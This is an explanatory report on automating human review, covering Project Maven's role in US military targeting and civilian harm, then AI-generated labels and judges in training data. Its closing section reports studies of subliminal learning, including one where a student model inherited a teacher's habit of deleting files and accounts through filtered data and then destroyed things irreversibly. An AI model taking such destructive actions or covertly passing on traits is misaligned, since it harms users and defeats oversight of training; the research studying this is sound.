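In April 2017 Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, set up a team to bring machine learning into military operations. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), directed the team first to "augment or automate" the analysis of drone video in the campaign against the Islamic State (ISIS). The software would detect objects, classify them and alert analysts.

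The US military was collecting far more video than its analysts could review. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, cites an estimate that American drones sent back 327,000 hours of video in 2011. In 2017 US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, may have collected about 700,000 hours. About 390 people working full time could watch that much video once, but following a live feed usually takes a team, whose members also have to record what they see and report it to troops. On a visit to Baghdad in 2016, Frank Kendall, a senior Pentagon official, learned that nobody was analysing the video from the smaller drones.

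Satellites produce even more. In 2022 the satellite company Maxar told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. At that speed, keeping up would take about 31,000 analysts. The figure comes from CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

The memo did not specify whether the software should help the analysts or replace them. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, Maven's first director, wanted it to help them. In November 2017 he told OTH, an online military journal, that his team was careful about using the word "automate" for analysis. He hoped to free analysts from staring at screens so that they could think harder and consider contrary views. He did not believe anyone had shown that the software reduced the number of staff needed, and he worried that decision-makers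 would take people away before it was ready. Seven years later, one of the main claims people made for Maven was that it allowed the same work to be done with fewer staff.

### From marking objects to proposing targets

Maven's first users, special operations units, were unimpressed. The software drew boxes around vehicles, buildings and people, but only about half of its detections were accurate, and it could not reliably distinguish men, women and children. The units still saw its potential and asked the engineers for features such as alerts about activity just outside the area an analyst was watching.

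Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data analysis company, took over as the main contractor and built the Maven Smart System, which shows data from many sources on a single map. In 2024 Central Command's version used 179 sources, including drone video, radar and intercepted signals. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who founded Maven, recalled that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it.

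Large language models came later and, according to a former Maven official cited by CSIS, can process thousands of detections, find patterns in them over time and help analysts develop possible courses of action. The table shows how CSIS and *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describe the division of work.

| Step | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering data | Combines the sources on one map | Choose which algorithms to run |
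| Finding objects | Detects and labels possible targets | Review the labels |
| Choosing targets | Highlights and recommends targets | Select targets, rule out unlawful ones and set priorities |
| Matching weapons | Ranks the available aircraft and other units by time, distance and fuel | Pick one |
| Approving the strike | Passes the request up the chain of command | Approve or refuse it |
| Assessing the result | Shows and stores images of the damage | Judge what the strike hit |

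A person therefore approves each strike. But people mostly see what the software has flagged, and its ranking affects which options they consider first. Flagging and ranking are partly autonomous, like the software's selection of mammograms that needed only one reader in the Swedish screening trial. If the software misses a family next to a target, the commander may approve the strike without knowing that they are there.

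A 2019 strike in Syria shows how serious the consequences of a detection can be. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the strike, drawing on a recent book about Maven by the journalist Katrina Manson. American special forces were raiding the ISIS leader's compound near Barisha, and most of their sensors were pointed at it. Maven's software detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander ordered an attack on it. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, who said that they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

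If the survivor's account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle. The mistake was to treat it as hostile, and a person made that judgement in the middle of a raid, when nobody would have had to make it without the software.

### How much time each decision gets

Probasco reports that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven with about 20 people, matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell that had over 2,000. It did so in exercises that began as simulations and ended with live fire at practice targets. The exercises involved no real civilians, and Probasco gives no error rates for either group. The comparison is good evidence that the software saves labour, but not that the decisions were equally sound.

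Cukor's percentages suggest that most of that labour was clerical. If 2,000 people spent 3% of their time on analysis, they did as much of it as 60 people working on analysis full-time. Even if software gathered all the data, 20 people would have only a third as much time for analysis as the old cell had. This comparison is rough, because the figures are round numbers from an advocate of the system and the old cell may have been inefficient at analysis too.

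Army leaders have a more ambitious aim, which is for firing units to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting both the targets they choose and those they dismiss. Nobody seems to have reported reaching that rate in combat. But in the 2026 war with Iran, the United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS says this was ten times what was possible before the Maven Smart System. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* puts the total at more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. Maven supported almost all of the American strikes, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026).

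The military has not said how many people approved these strikes. The next table assumes that each decision needs one person's full attention and that approvers staff their posts around the clock without breaks.

| Rate | One approver on duty | Ten approvers on duty | Fifty approvers on duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 decisions an hour (the Army's aim) | 3.6 seconds each | 36 seconds | 3 minutes |
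| 1,000 targets in 24 hours (first day in Iran) | 86 seconds | 14 minutes | 72 minutes |
| 13,000 targets in 38 days (Iran) | 4 minutes | 42 minutes | 3.5 hours |

At the rates in Iran, ten approvers would have had enough time to examine each target seriously. Many of the first day's targets were probably fixed sites that planners had studied for months, so the final approval would have been the last of several checks. The Army's aim is harder to defend, because a single approver would have little more time for each decision than Cigna's doctors spent on their nominal reviews, and even ten approvers would have barely half a minute per decision.

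Some decisions need less time than others. If 900 of the 1,000 were obvious dismissals that took ten seconds each, ten people would have four and a half minutes for each of the remaining 100. This works only if the software makes it easy to recognise the targets that should be dismissed. If it presents a school as a barracks, a reviewer who looks quickly will not see that the case is difficult.

### How often the software is right

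Bloomberg reported in 2024 that people in the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for the Maven software. Maven's figure fell below 30% in snow. Bloomberg did not report how many images the test used or how it counted false alarms. The 60% could be recall, meaning the software missed four tanks in ten, or precision, meaning four in ten of the objects it labeled as tanks were something else. The second would be much more dangerous for civilians.

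These figures are also out of date. CSIS writes that performance has improved dramatically since 2024, but gives no new error rate. Even the old software could be useful on video that nobody would otherwise watch, since finding 60% of the tanks is better than finding none. But the case for removing people was weak, because people were better than the software at this task, and Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together did better than either alone mainly in such cases.

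The weather problem also shows why the military needs people who know the task well. Probasco describes soldiers who noticed an algorithm performing worse as the weather changed and told the developers, who improved it. Soldiers who had only ever approved the software's output might not have noticed.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia

Airwars, a group that records civilian harm from military action, made the most direct attempt to measure Maven's effect on civilians. It compared alleged American strikes in Somalia in the two years before and the two years after December 2017, when the military introduced Maven at the Baledogle airbase. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) presents the analysis, and *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises the numbers.

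| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect more deaths per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from roughly 9 out of 64 to somewhat over 30 out of 153, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

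Two US policies also changed, and either change could have increased both the number of strikes and the deaths from each one without Maven. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities". The Intercept (2020) reported that this removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians, though the White House would neither confirm nor deny it. The administration also let lower-ranking commanders authorise strikes (Oladipo, 2026, *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump*).

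The "before" period therefore mixes about 15 months under strict rules with nine months under looser ones. Comparing only those nine months with the following two years would remove part of the effect of the new rules, though the number of strikes would be small. It would be much better to compare strikes that used Maven with those that did not, but which strikes used it is classified.

The counts are uncertain too. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that declared or likely American actions killed at least 91 civilians from 2007 onwards. The Maven analysis counts at least 104 in only four of those years, but it covers all alleged strikes, presumably including some for which American responsibility is less certain. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information from before 2019, and a change in how thoroughly people recorded deaths could also affect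 the trend.

The analysis cannot show that Maven caused the deaths, and Shabibi acknowledges the other causes. It is evidence against the claim that the technology made strikes safer, which he found no evidence to support. Manson reports that the first models' detection accuracy was below 30% in new terrain and sometimes below 10%. Shabibi cites these figures but does not say that they apply to Somalia.

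Software can also increase civilian deaths by increasing the number of strikes, even if each strike is as accurate as before. Finding more targets was one of Maven's purposes. If each strike carries the same risk to civilians and the military carries out twice as many, about twice as many civilians will die. The firm in the worked example similarly made more errors when cheaper processing led it to handle more items. Whether the extra strikes are worth it depends on what they achieve, which the death count does not measure.

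Colin Carroll, who was responsible for integrating Maven, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars. Manson adds that the operational risks of a mistake were lower there. Manson probably means risks to the US military, because a wrong strike harms a Somali family as much as any other. In terms of the break-even rule, the military tested an unreliable system where the military itself would bear the smallest share of the loss from a mistake.

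### The school in Minab

On the first day of the Iran war, an American Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. UN and Iranian officials say it killed at least 168 people, more than 100 of them under 12. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, which found that the school had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016.

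News reports have pointed to outdated target data, and the history of the wall fits that explanation. The Pentagon announced an investigation, but nobody has established what part AI played, if any. Maven played a role in almost all of the strikes, so the target probably passed through the system at some stage, but an old database entry can cause such a mistake without any machine learning.

If the database did list the school as part of the base, a commander who checked the strike against it would have found no discrepancy, whether he had 86 seconds or an hour. More time helps reviewers only if they use it to check independent evidence, such as a recent photograph.

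Software might have helped here, since the wall had been visible from space for about ten years. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, mentions experts who want targets automatically checked against public sources such as Google Maps, with any anomaly sent to a person. Checking every target on the list this way would cost little compared with a missile, and it would add a safeguard without removing the human one.

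### Israel's Lavender system

In April 2024 the magazines +972 and Local Call reported a more extreme case of fast approval in Israel. They interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. The officers said that in the first weeks of the war it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The number depended on where the army set the threshold score.

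According to the officers, staff first checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that about 90% were correct. The army then approved the list for general use, and officers no longer had to examine the intelligence behind each name. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man, since the armed groups had no women in those roles.

This account follows the pattern of an organisation that runs an audit, finds an error rate it can accept, and drops the full review. An error rate of 10% would mean that 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked. Checking every name for 20 seconds would take about 206 hours, or five weeks of work for one person. The check would still miss every man the software had wrongly marked. If a life is at stake and one name in ten is wrong, the break-even rule justifies a long, careful review of each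 name. An army would settle for 20 seconds only if it gave those errors little weight or thought delay would be extremely harmful.

The Israeli army rejected this description, saying that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence on members of armed groups, not a list of people whom soldiers could attack. It denied using AI to identify terrorists and said that analysts had to examine each target independently to make sure it met the requirements of international law and the army's own rules.

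The two accounts differ on what the staff did, and outsiders cannot settle the matter without the army's records. The magazines' several sources described the same practice, but all were anonymous. The army's statement describes what its rules required, which does not rule out a 20-second review. As with UnitedHealth's software for predicting nursing home stays, a tool can decide most cases even if it is officially only a guide. AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the soaring number of civilian deaths in Gaza increased fears about such tools, but the rules on acceptable civilian losses and the choice of weapons also affected that number.

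### The case for speed

Speed can save lives, most obviously those of the military's own people. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads US Air Force Special Operations Command, said that AI cut the time needed to get intelligence about threats to an aircraft's crew from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. When a review takes 20 minutes, it makes sense to send the warning without waiting for a person, because a pilot may die if the warning is late but may only have to change course if it is false.

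Speed may also protect civilians in some cases. A commander who approves a strike from a two-hour-old image does not know who has entered the building since. A shorter gap between the image and the strike reduces the risk of hitting people who arrived after it was taken. Probasco describes the manual process as open to error from collecting the data to granting permission to fire, and software may remove some of those errors. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war.

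CSIS likewise writes that the Maven Smart System can speed up decisions without sacrificing analytical rigour. These are reasonable hopes, but nobody has published error rates that would support them. Shanahan originally wanted to use the time the software saved for harder thinking. An army can also use that time to strike more targets, and the strike rates in Iran suggest that at least part of it was used that way.

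Information about whether the software makes strikes more or less accurate is becoming harder to get. Oladipo reports that the US command for Africa has stopped giving reporters casualty estimates, a measure it calls temporary. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* points out that no rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after a strike causes grave civilian harm. Such audits would provide the missing information, as audit samples do in other pipelines.

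### Enemies who may act faster

An army that keeps its human check fears losing a battle, whereas the organisations in the earlier sections risked higher costs or a longer backlog. Shanahan said in 2017 that the United States would fall behind if it did not adopt AI, and pointed to China's investment of billions of dollars.

The same reasoning now appears in official doctrine. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved new principles for choosing targets but did not publish them. Bloomberg obtained the document. It describes current practice as having a human in the loop and looks ahead to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put the human on the loop. It adds that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems". It also warns against relying too heavily on AI output and says commanders remain responsible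 for following the law of war.

In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command and said "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

The strength of the argument depends on the target. A ship under attack by dozens of missiles may have only seconds to respond, and its defences could fail if a person had to approve each shot. Something similar may soon be true of drones, which already cause an estimated 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine. A commander may have several minutes to decide whether to strike a mobile missile launcher. A naval base doesn't move, so an enemy's speed is rarely a good reason to hurry the decision to bomb it. Most of the harm described in this section did not come from systems that had to react in seconds.

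Speed also creates military risks. An enemy will try to deceive the software, as Shanahan acknowledged, for instance with decoys that look like missile launchers. People fall for decoys too, but a program that acts alone can repeat the mistake hundreds of times before anyone notices. Two opposing autonomous systems could also escalate a clash before either government had decided to fight. An army that expects these problems has a selfish reason to keep some decisions slow, and both sides would gain from agreeing to do so if each could verify the other's compliance. Verification would be difficult because satellites could not detect the removal of an approval step from software.

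### What American policy requires

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban such weapons or require a person to approve each shot. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The exemptions include some operator-supervised weapons that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks, where the argument for speed is strongest.

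The word "appropriate" can be interpreted in many ways. Campaigners want a stricter standard, usually "meaningful human control", and UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. A flexible standard has some merit, because a missile defence system and a list of names require different amounts of human judgement. But it also lets the military reduce the amount without changing the rule. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that a more basic problem is that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

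The Maven Smart System probably falls outside the definition, because a person selects the target. A system that proposes 1,000 targets an hour to a commander who approves nearly all of them would also fall outside it. The same gap exists in international law. In November 2026, countries were deciding at a UN conference whether to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of Shabibi's article, the definition under discussion covers only systems that both select and strike a target. A treaty with that definition might encourage armies to keep a human approval step, but it would not make the approval meaningful.

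In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days to reflect AI's growing capabilities. That deadline fell in early September, so a new version may differ from the wording above. His memo also called for AI systems that respect the chain of command. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that Congress has been working on its own rules. For now, the Pentagon maintains that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

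### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can also try to limit how the military uses its models. Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, was the first leading AI developer to put its models on classified military networks, and Claude supplied the language features of the Maven Smart System. Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. When Anthropic and the Pentagon renegotiated their contract in 2026, the Pentagon demanded that the company drop these restrictions and allow "any lawful use".

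Anthropic refused. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force. Hegseth insisted that the company allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation meant to protect against sabotage by foreign adversaries. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Anthropic sued, with mixed results so far.

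Anthropic objected to removing human approval of strikes, not to military targeting as such. The military used Claude through Maven during the Iran war, when people still approved the strikes. The Pentagon said that its AI did not select or strike targets by itself. The immediate disagreement was therefore less about what the military was doing than about who would decide whether it could remove human approval later.

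The Pentagon has a serious argument about authority. Voters can replace a government but not the management of a software company, and a commander cannot easily plan around restrictions that a supplier might interpret differently during a war. But the developer may know better than the buyer where its model fails. A manufacturer that warned against using an engine at high altitude would not normally face a sabotage designation. If the military thinks a developer's limit is mistaken, it can buy from someone else.

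SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have already agreed to provide their technology on the Pentagon's classified networks, although CSIS could not say which of their models, if any, would run in the Maven Smart System. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that replacing Claude was slow because secure systems are hard to connect to, and that the military would never again depend on a single model. Maven continued after Google withdrew in 2018 because Palantir was willing to work on it. One company's refusal can delay the removal of human approval and make the government argue for it in public, but it can prevent the removal only if rival suppliers also refuse or a law applies to all of them.

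## Labelling and filtering the data that train AI models

The language models that Meta uses to moderate posts, and the one inside the Maven Smart System, are themselves trained on data from large pipelines. These pipelines process far more web pages, pictures and sample answers than people could review, so developers have given much of the selecting, labelling and judging to earlier models.

### From raw text to a trained model

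A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the text before it. Developers usually train one in stages:

1. Pretraining. They collect text, mostly from the public web, discard the worst of it and train the model on the rest.
2. Fine-tuning. They train it on a much smaller set of questions with good answers, so that it answers a question instead of just continuing the text.
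3. Training on preferences. The model writes several answers to a question, a judge picks the better one, and further training makes answers of that kind more likely.

The break-even rule gives little reason to check each item here, because one wrong label among hundreds of thousands has almost no effect on the finished model. The danger is many labels being wrong in the same way, because the model learns consistent errors. There are also no appeals, because a web page's author will not find out that a filter discarded it.

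### Choosing which web pages to keep

FineWeb-Edu, a 2024 collection of educational web pages, is a well-documented example of filtering. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) describe in *The FineWeb Datasets* how they built it at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They started with 96 snapshots of the web from the public archive Common Crawl. After they removed duplicates and applied simple rules on language, repetition and punctuation, 15 trillion tokens remained. Reading that much at 250 words a minute would take roughly 400,000 people a year.

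They then selected the educational pages in three steps:

1. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a large language model from Meta, scored 460,000 random pages from 0 to 5 for educational quality. The instructions told it to focus on school-level knowledge, so that it would not favour highly technical pages.
2. The researchers trained a small classifier on 410,000 of these scores and tested it on the other 50,000.
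3. They ran the classifier on the whole collection, which took 6,000 hours of computing on H100 chips, and kept the pages that scored at least 3.

This left 1.3 trillion tokens, or about 9% of the collection. The classifier had an F1 score of 82%, but the researchers measured it against Llama's scores, so it shows how well the classifier copies Llama, not whether a teacher would agree with either.

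Training two otherwise identical small models, one on each collection, was a better test because the results don't depend on Llama's ratings. The filtered text raised the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, from 33% to 37%, and the score on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%. However, a filter that selects school-like text can be expected to help with school-like exams. The filter also cut pages about business, entertainment and travel, and the model trained on what remained was generally worse at predicting Reddit posts and tweets in African American English.

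People could have scored the sample, though not the full collection. At one minute a page, the sample would have taken about 7,700 hours and cost about $230,000 at the worked example's rate of $30 an hour. Using a model instead saved money and time, and the small classifier would have worked the same way with human scores.

Developers still use this method. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) applied it to German, using a newer Llama model to score 500,000 pages for coherence, information value and educational quality. For Romanian, *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) used 100 texts to choose the model that would label the rest. People had scored only 50 of them, and the other 50 were translations from FineWeb-Edu that kept their original classifier scores.

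Some filters also learn from text that a model wrote. *GneissWeb* (2025) trained one on 200,000 examples of good documents, 190,000 of which were written by the language model Mixtral. Such a filter could learn to prefer pages that read like Mixtral's writing, whatever their content.

*It's All Training* (2026) goes further, presenting an entirely synthetic training collection. The researchers checked its quality by scoring 100 English documents from each of six collections with the FineWeb-Edu classifier, and theirs ranked first. They call this evaluation independent because they had already used a different classifier. Using a second classifier guards against the quirks of a single one, but the check adds no human judgement, because a model wrote the documents and the second classifier was trained on another model's ratings.

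### Labelling pictures

Image models need labelled examples too. Meta's SAM 3 draws an outline, called a mask, around every object in a picture that matches a phrase such as "yellow school bus". To train it, Meta needed millions of pictures with correct masks. Drawing masks is slow, but models had already sped it up for an earlier version. *From SAM to SAM 2* (2024) reports that annotators needed 37.8 seconds for each video frame when a model only suggested the initial masks, and 7.4 seconds once another model carried masks from one frame to the next.

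For SAM 3, Meta automated the checking as well. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes a process in which one model proposes phrases and another draws masks for the matching objects. A verifier then checks whether each mask is good and whether any matching object lacks one. People correct the pictures that fail.

At first, people did all the verification, helping to produce 4.3 million picture-phrase pairs. The researchers then trained language models as verifiers, using the human verifiers' decisions to accept or reject. This roughly doubled the speed, and the next phase added 122 million pairs. At ten seconds a pair, checking them all by hand would have taken nearly 190 people a year. When the researchers moved to new kinds of picture, the models could check the quality of a mask without further training, but they needed some new human labels to check whether any object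 was missing.

Finally, Meta ran the process without people and produced another 1.4 billion masks, about 27 times as many as in the main collection. It kept people for the test data, where three experts labelled examples because a phrase such as "large" can have several valid readings. A pipeline can drop human review of its training data fairly safely if it keeps a good human test set, because a bad batch of labels should then lower the test score.

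Like medical indexers, the SAM 3 verifiers produced the data that allowed software to take over most of their work. Contract workers who rate the answers of Google's AI feared they were doing the same. In September 2025, WIRED reported that their employer, GlobalLogic, had laid off more than 200 of them. According to Business Standard (2025), WIRED found that internal documents suggested GlobalLogic was training a system to rate the answers automatically. But Tom's Hardware's *Google terminates 200 AI contractors* notes that it is unclear whether that system was ready, and many of the workers instead blamed the layoffs on their complaints about pay.

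### Judging which answer is better

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on the fact that it is often easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one. People compare pairs of answers, and engineers train a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. The reward model then scores new answers without human review while the language model trains to get higher scores, so even in RLHF people see only a small sample of the answers.

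In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model makes the comparisons instead of people. Researchers at Anthropic introduced it in 2022 with Constitutional AI, which has two stages. In the first, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a short list of written principles, and trains on the rewritten versions. In the second, a model chooses which of two answers fits the principles better, and those choices train the reward model. Anthropic used AI choices for harmlessness and kept human ones for helpfulness.

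*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023), a Google study, directly compared AI feedback with human feedback, which Anthropic had not done. An AI judge read two candidate answers, wrote out its reasons, and gave a probability that each was better. The researchers trained some models on the judge's choices and otherwise similar models on human choices, and human raters evaluated the results. The baseline is the model before either kind of feedback.

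| Measure | AI feedback | Human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries that raters preferred to the baseline's | 71% | 73% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 59% | 61% |
| Helpful answers that raters preferred to the baseline's | 63% | 64% |
| Answers that raters judged harmless (baseline 64%) | 88% | 76% |
| Human choices between summaries that the reward model predicted | 74.2% | 79.3% |

The AI judge was as good as people for summaries and helpfulness, and better for harmlessness. The last row is surprising because the reward model trained on AI choices agreed with people less than the one trained on human choices did, yet it led to summaries that people liked as much. Agreement with human labels is evidently an imperfect measure of a judge's usefulness.

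Lee and colleagues estimated that a label costs $0.06 from an AI and $0.67 from a person. At those rates, labelling the 92,000 comparisons in the summary data would cost about $5,500 with AI and $62,000 with people. The gap has since widened. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts the 2026 cost of a preference at $1 to more than $10 from a human and less than one cent from an AI. It recommends trying AI feedback first but predicts that larger operations will eventually add human feedback, the opposite of the usual order in this report.

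The textbook's reason is that human data has high noise and low bias. If people make unrelated mistakes in a quarter of their comparisons, the mistakes largely cancel out over many labels. But more labels from an AI judge that always prefers the more confident of two answers will only reinforce that preference in the model being trained.

### What developers do now

In mathematics and programming, developers can often use a program to check the answer, but other tasks still need a judge. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had its model give feedback on its own answers to open-ended questions, with several of its judgements put to a vote. On a benchmark of such judgements, a vote of six raised the model's accuracy from 87.0% to 89.6%.

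Many developers now give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds such criteria in the technical reports for Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4. DeepSeek-V4 also uses a model as the judge for tasks that are hard to verify. The survey warns that companies often only partly document these practices, so outsiders cannot tell how much human judgement remains in them.

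Research projects combine human and model judgments in different proportions. *EnGRICH* (2026) trained a judge model on 60,000 comparisons, 12,000 of which came with criticism derived from people. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) trained a model to judge stories, largely using the votes of other models, including versions of Gemini and Claude, and kept only the pairs on which the voting models mostly agreed. Filtering by agreement removes random mistakes but keeps the ones that the models share. Similarly, a majority vote of students made the misses in rare cancer images worse.

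### Errors of model judges

AI judges are influenced by factors unrelated to the quality of an answer. Lee and colleagues found that the order of two answers affected which one the judge chose, especially when the judge was a smaller model. They corrected for this by asking twice, with the order reversed the second time, and averaging the results. This doubles the cost of each label, although AI labels are cheap.

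Length is harder to correct for, because a longer answer may be more complete. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that judges' scores rose with length, but people also give longer answers higher scores. In Google's experiment, the models trained on feedback wrote summaries about a fifth longer than the baseline's, and their lead with human raters shrank by more than half after adjustment for length.

A judge may also favour its own answers. This is hard to measure because a good model's text may deserve the high rating it gives itself, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out. *Play Favorites* used human scores to account for quality and tested whether judges still favoured their own output. GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, while Llama 3 8B marked its own output down. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites further studies in which judges favoured models from the same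 family or models that behave similarly.

Self-preference distorts a comparison between two companies' models. It matters less when both answers come from the same model, as in DeepSeek's self-feedback, because the bias favors both equally. But some researchers link the bias to how predictable a text is to the judge. If they are right, a model judging itself would still reward its most typical answers, and its answers would gradually become less varied.

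### Wrong conclusions from model-made labels

Social scientists label text for a different purpose, such as testing whether one party's manifestos are more right-wing than another's. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) used 18 language models to label text for 37 tasks from 21 published studies. They used the resulting 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses and compared each conclusion with the one the original labels supported.

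The best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, and the smallest about half the time. The error rate ranged from 5% for detecting humour to more than 65% for classifying ideology. It approached 70% when a result was close to the usual threshold of statistical significance. Most errors were missed effects rather than false positives.

These rates are much higher than the models' accuracy would suggest, because a conclusion depends on differences between groups. Suppose 20% of posts from each of two groups are hostile, and the model labels them all correctly except that it also marks 5% of one group's harmless posts as hostile. It labels about 98% of all posts correctly, but its labels show 24% hostility in one group and 20% in the other. With enough posts, that gap will appear statistically significant.

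A dishonest researcher could also choose the model and the wording of the instructions to get a particular answer. Baumann and colleagues could produce an effect for 94.4% of the hypotheses where none existed, and reverse the direction of 68.3% of the real effects.

Using only 100 human labels kept false positives to about 10%, compared with 30% to 40% for mixtures of human and model labels without a statistical correction. This comparison favours the human labels, because they came from the same set that defined the right answer. Such a small sample also misses many real effects. Even with 1,000 human labels, about 20% of all conclusions were wrong. Statistical corrections also reduced false positives, but some raised the share of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. The best models in the study date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may do better, but accuracy explained little of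 the difference in risk, so they may not remove the risk.

### Traits that pass through harmless data

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up a trait from another model's output even when the output has nothing to do with the trait. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment as follows:

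1. They instructed a model, the teacher, to be obsessed with an animal, and had it continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. They discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers and separators.
3. They trained a fresh copy of the model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining replies.
4. They asked the student about its favourite animal.

The model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training, and in up to 50.4% after training on numbers generated by a teacher model with a strong preference for wolves. With a different introductory instruction during training and testing, the figure reached 97.9%.

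A theorem by Cloud and colleagues, as stated in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026), helps to explain this. If the teacher and the student start from the same model, one small enough training step on any of the teacher's output, whatever its subject, moves the student's internal numbers towards the teacher's on average. In keeping with this, *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found much weaker transfer between different models. The condition of a shared starting model is realistic, because developers often train a model on the output of a closely related one.

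Nief and colleagues doubt that the effect is robust. They mostly used LoRA, a form of training that needs less computing power because it leaves the model's original numbers unchanged and adds a small set of new ones. The effect was strongest when the added set was of medium size and disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also nearly disappeared when the introductory instruction differed between training and testing. However, *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) found that the student's measured lean towards the trait more than quadrupled as the data grew from 10,000 to 60,000 rows. A result from 10,000 examples may therefore not hold for training on millions.

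In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) tested whether a harmful trait could pass from one model to another through filtered data. They trained a teacher model to delete files and accounts, then had it carry out 400 safe tasks, such as listing folders. They removed every record that mentioned deletion or any of about two dozen related words, and trained a student model on the rest. The student then faced 100 new tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, in which it could either delete something or choose a milder action. It chose deletion first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the untrained model. When the student could carry out its actions, 33.9% of its attempts ended with something permanently destroyed, compared with 6.4% for the untrained model.

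The researchers used a second teacher, which preferred reversible actions, to show that part of this rise came from the training itself and not from the teacher's habit. Results from repeated runs ranged from 8.8% to 59.8%. The students all used LoRA, so the doubts Nief and colleagues raised apply here too.

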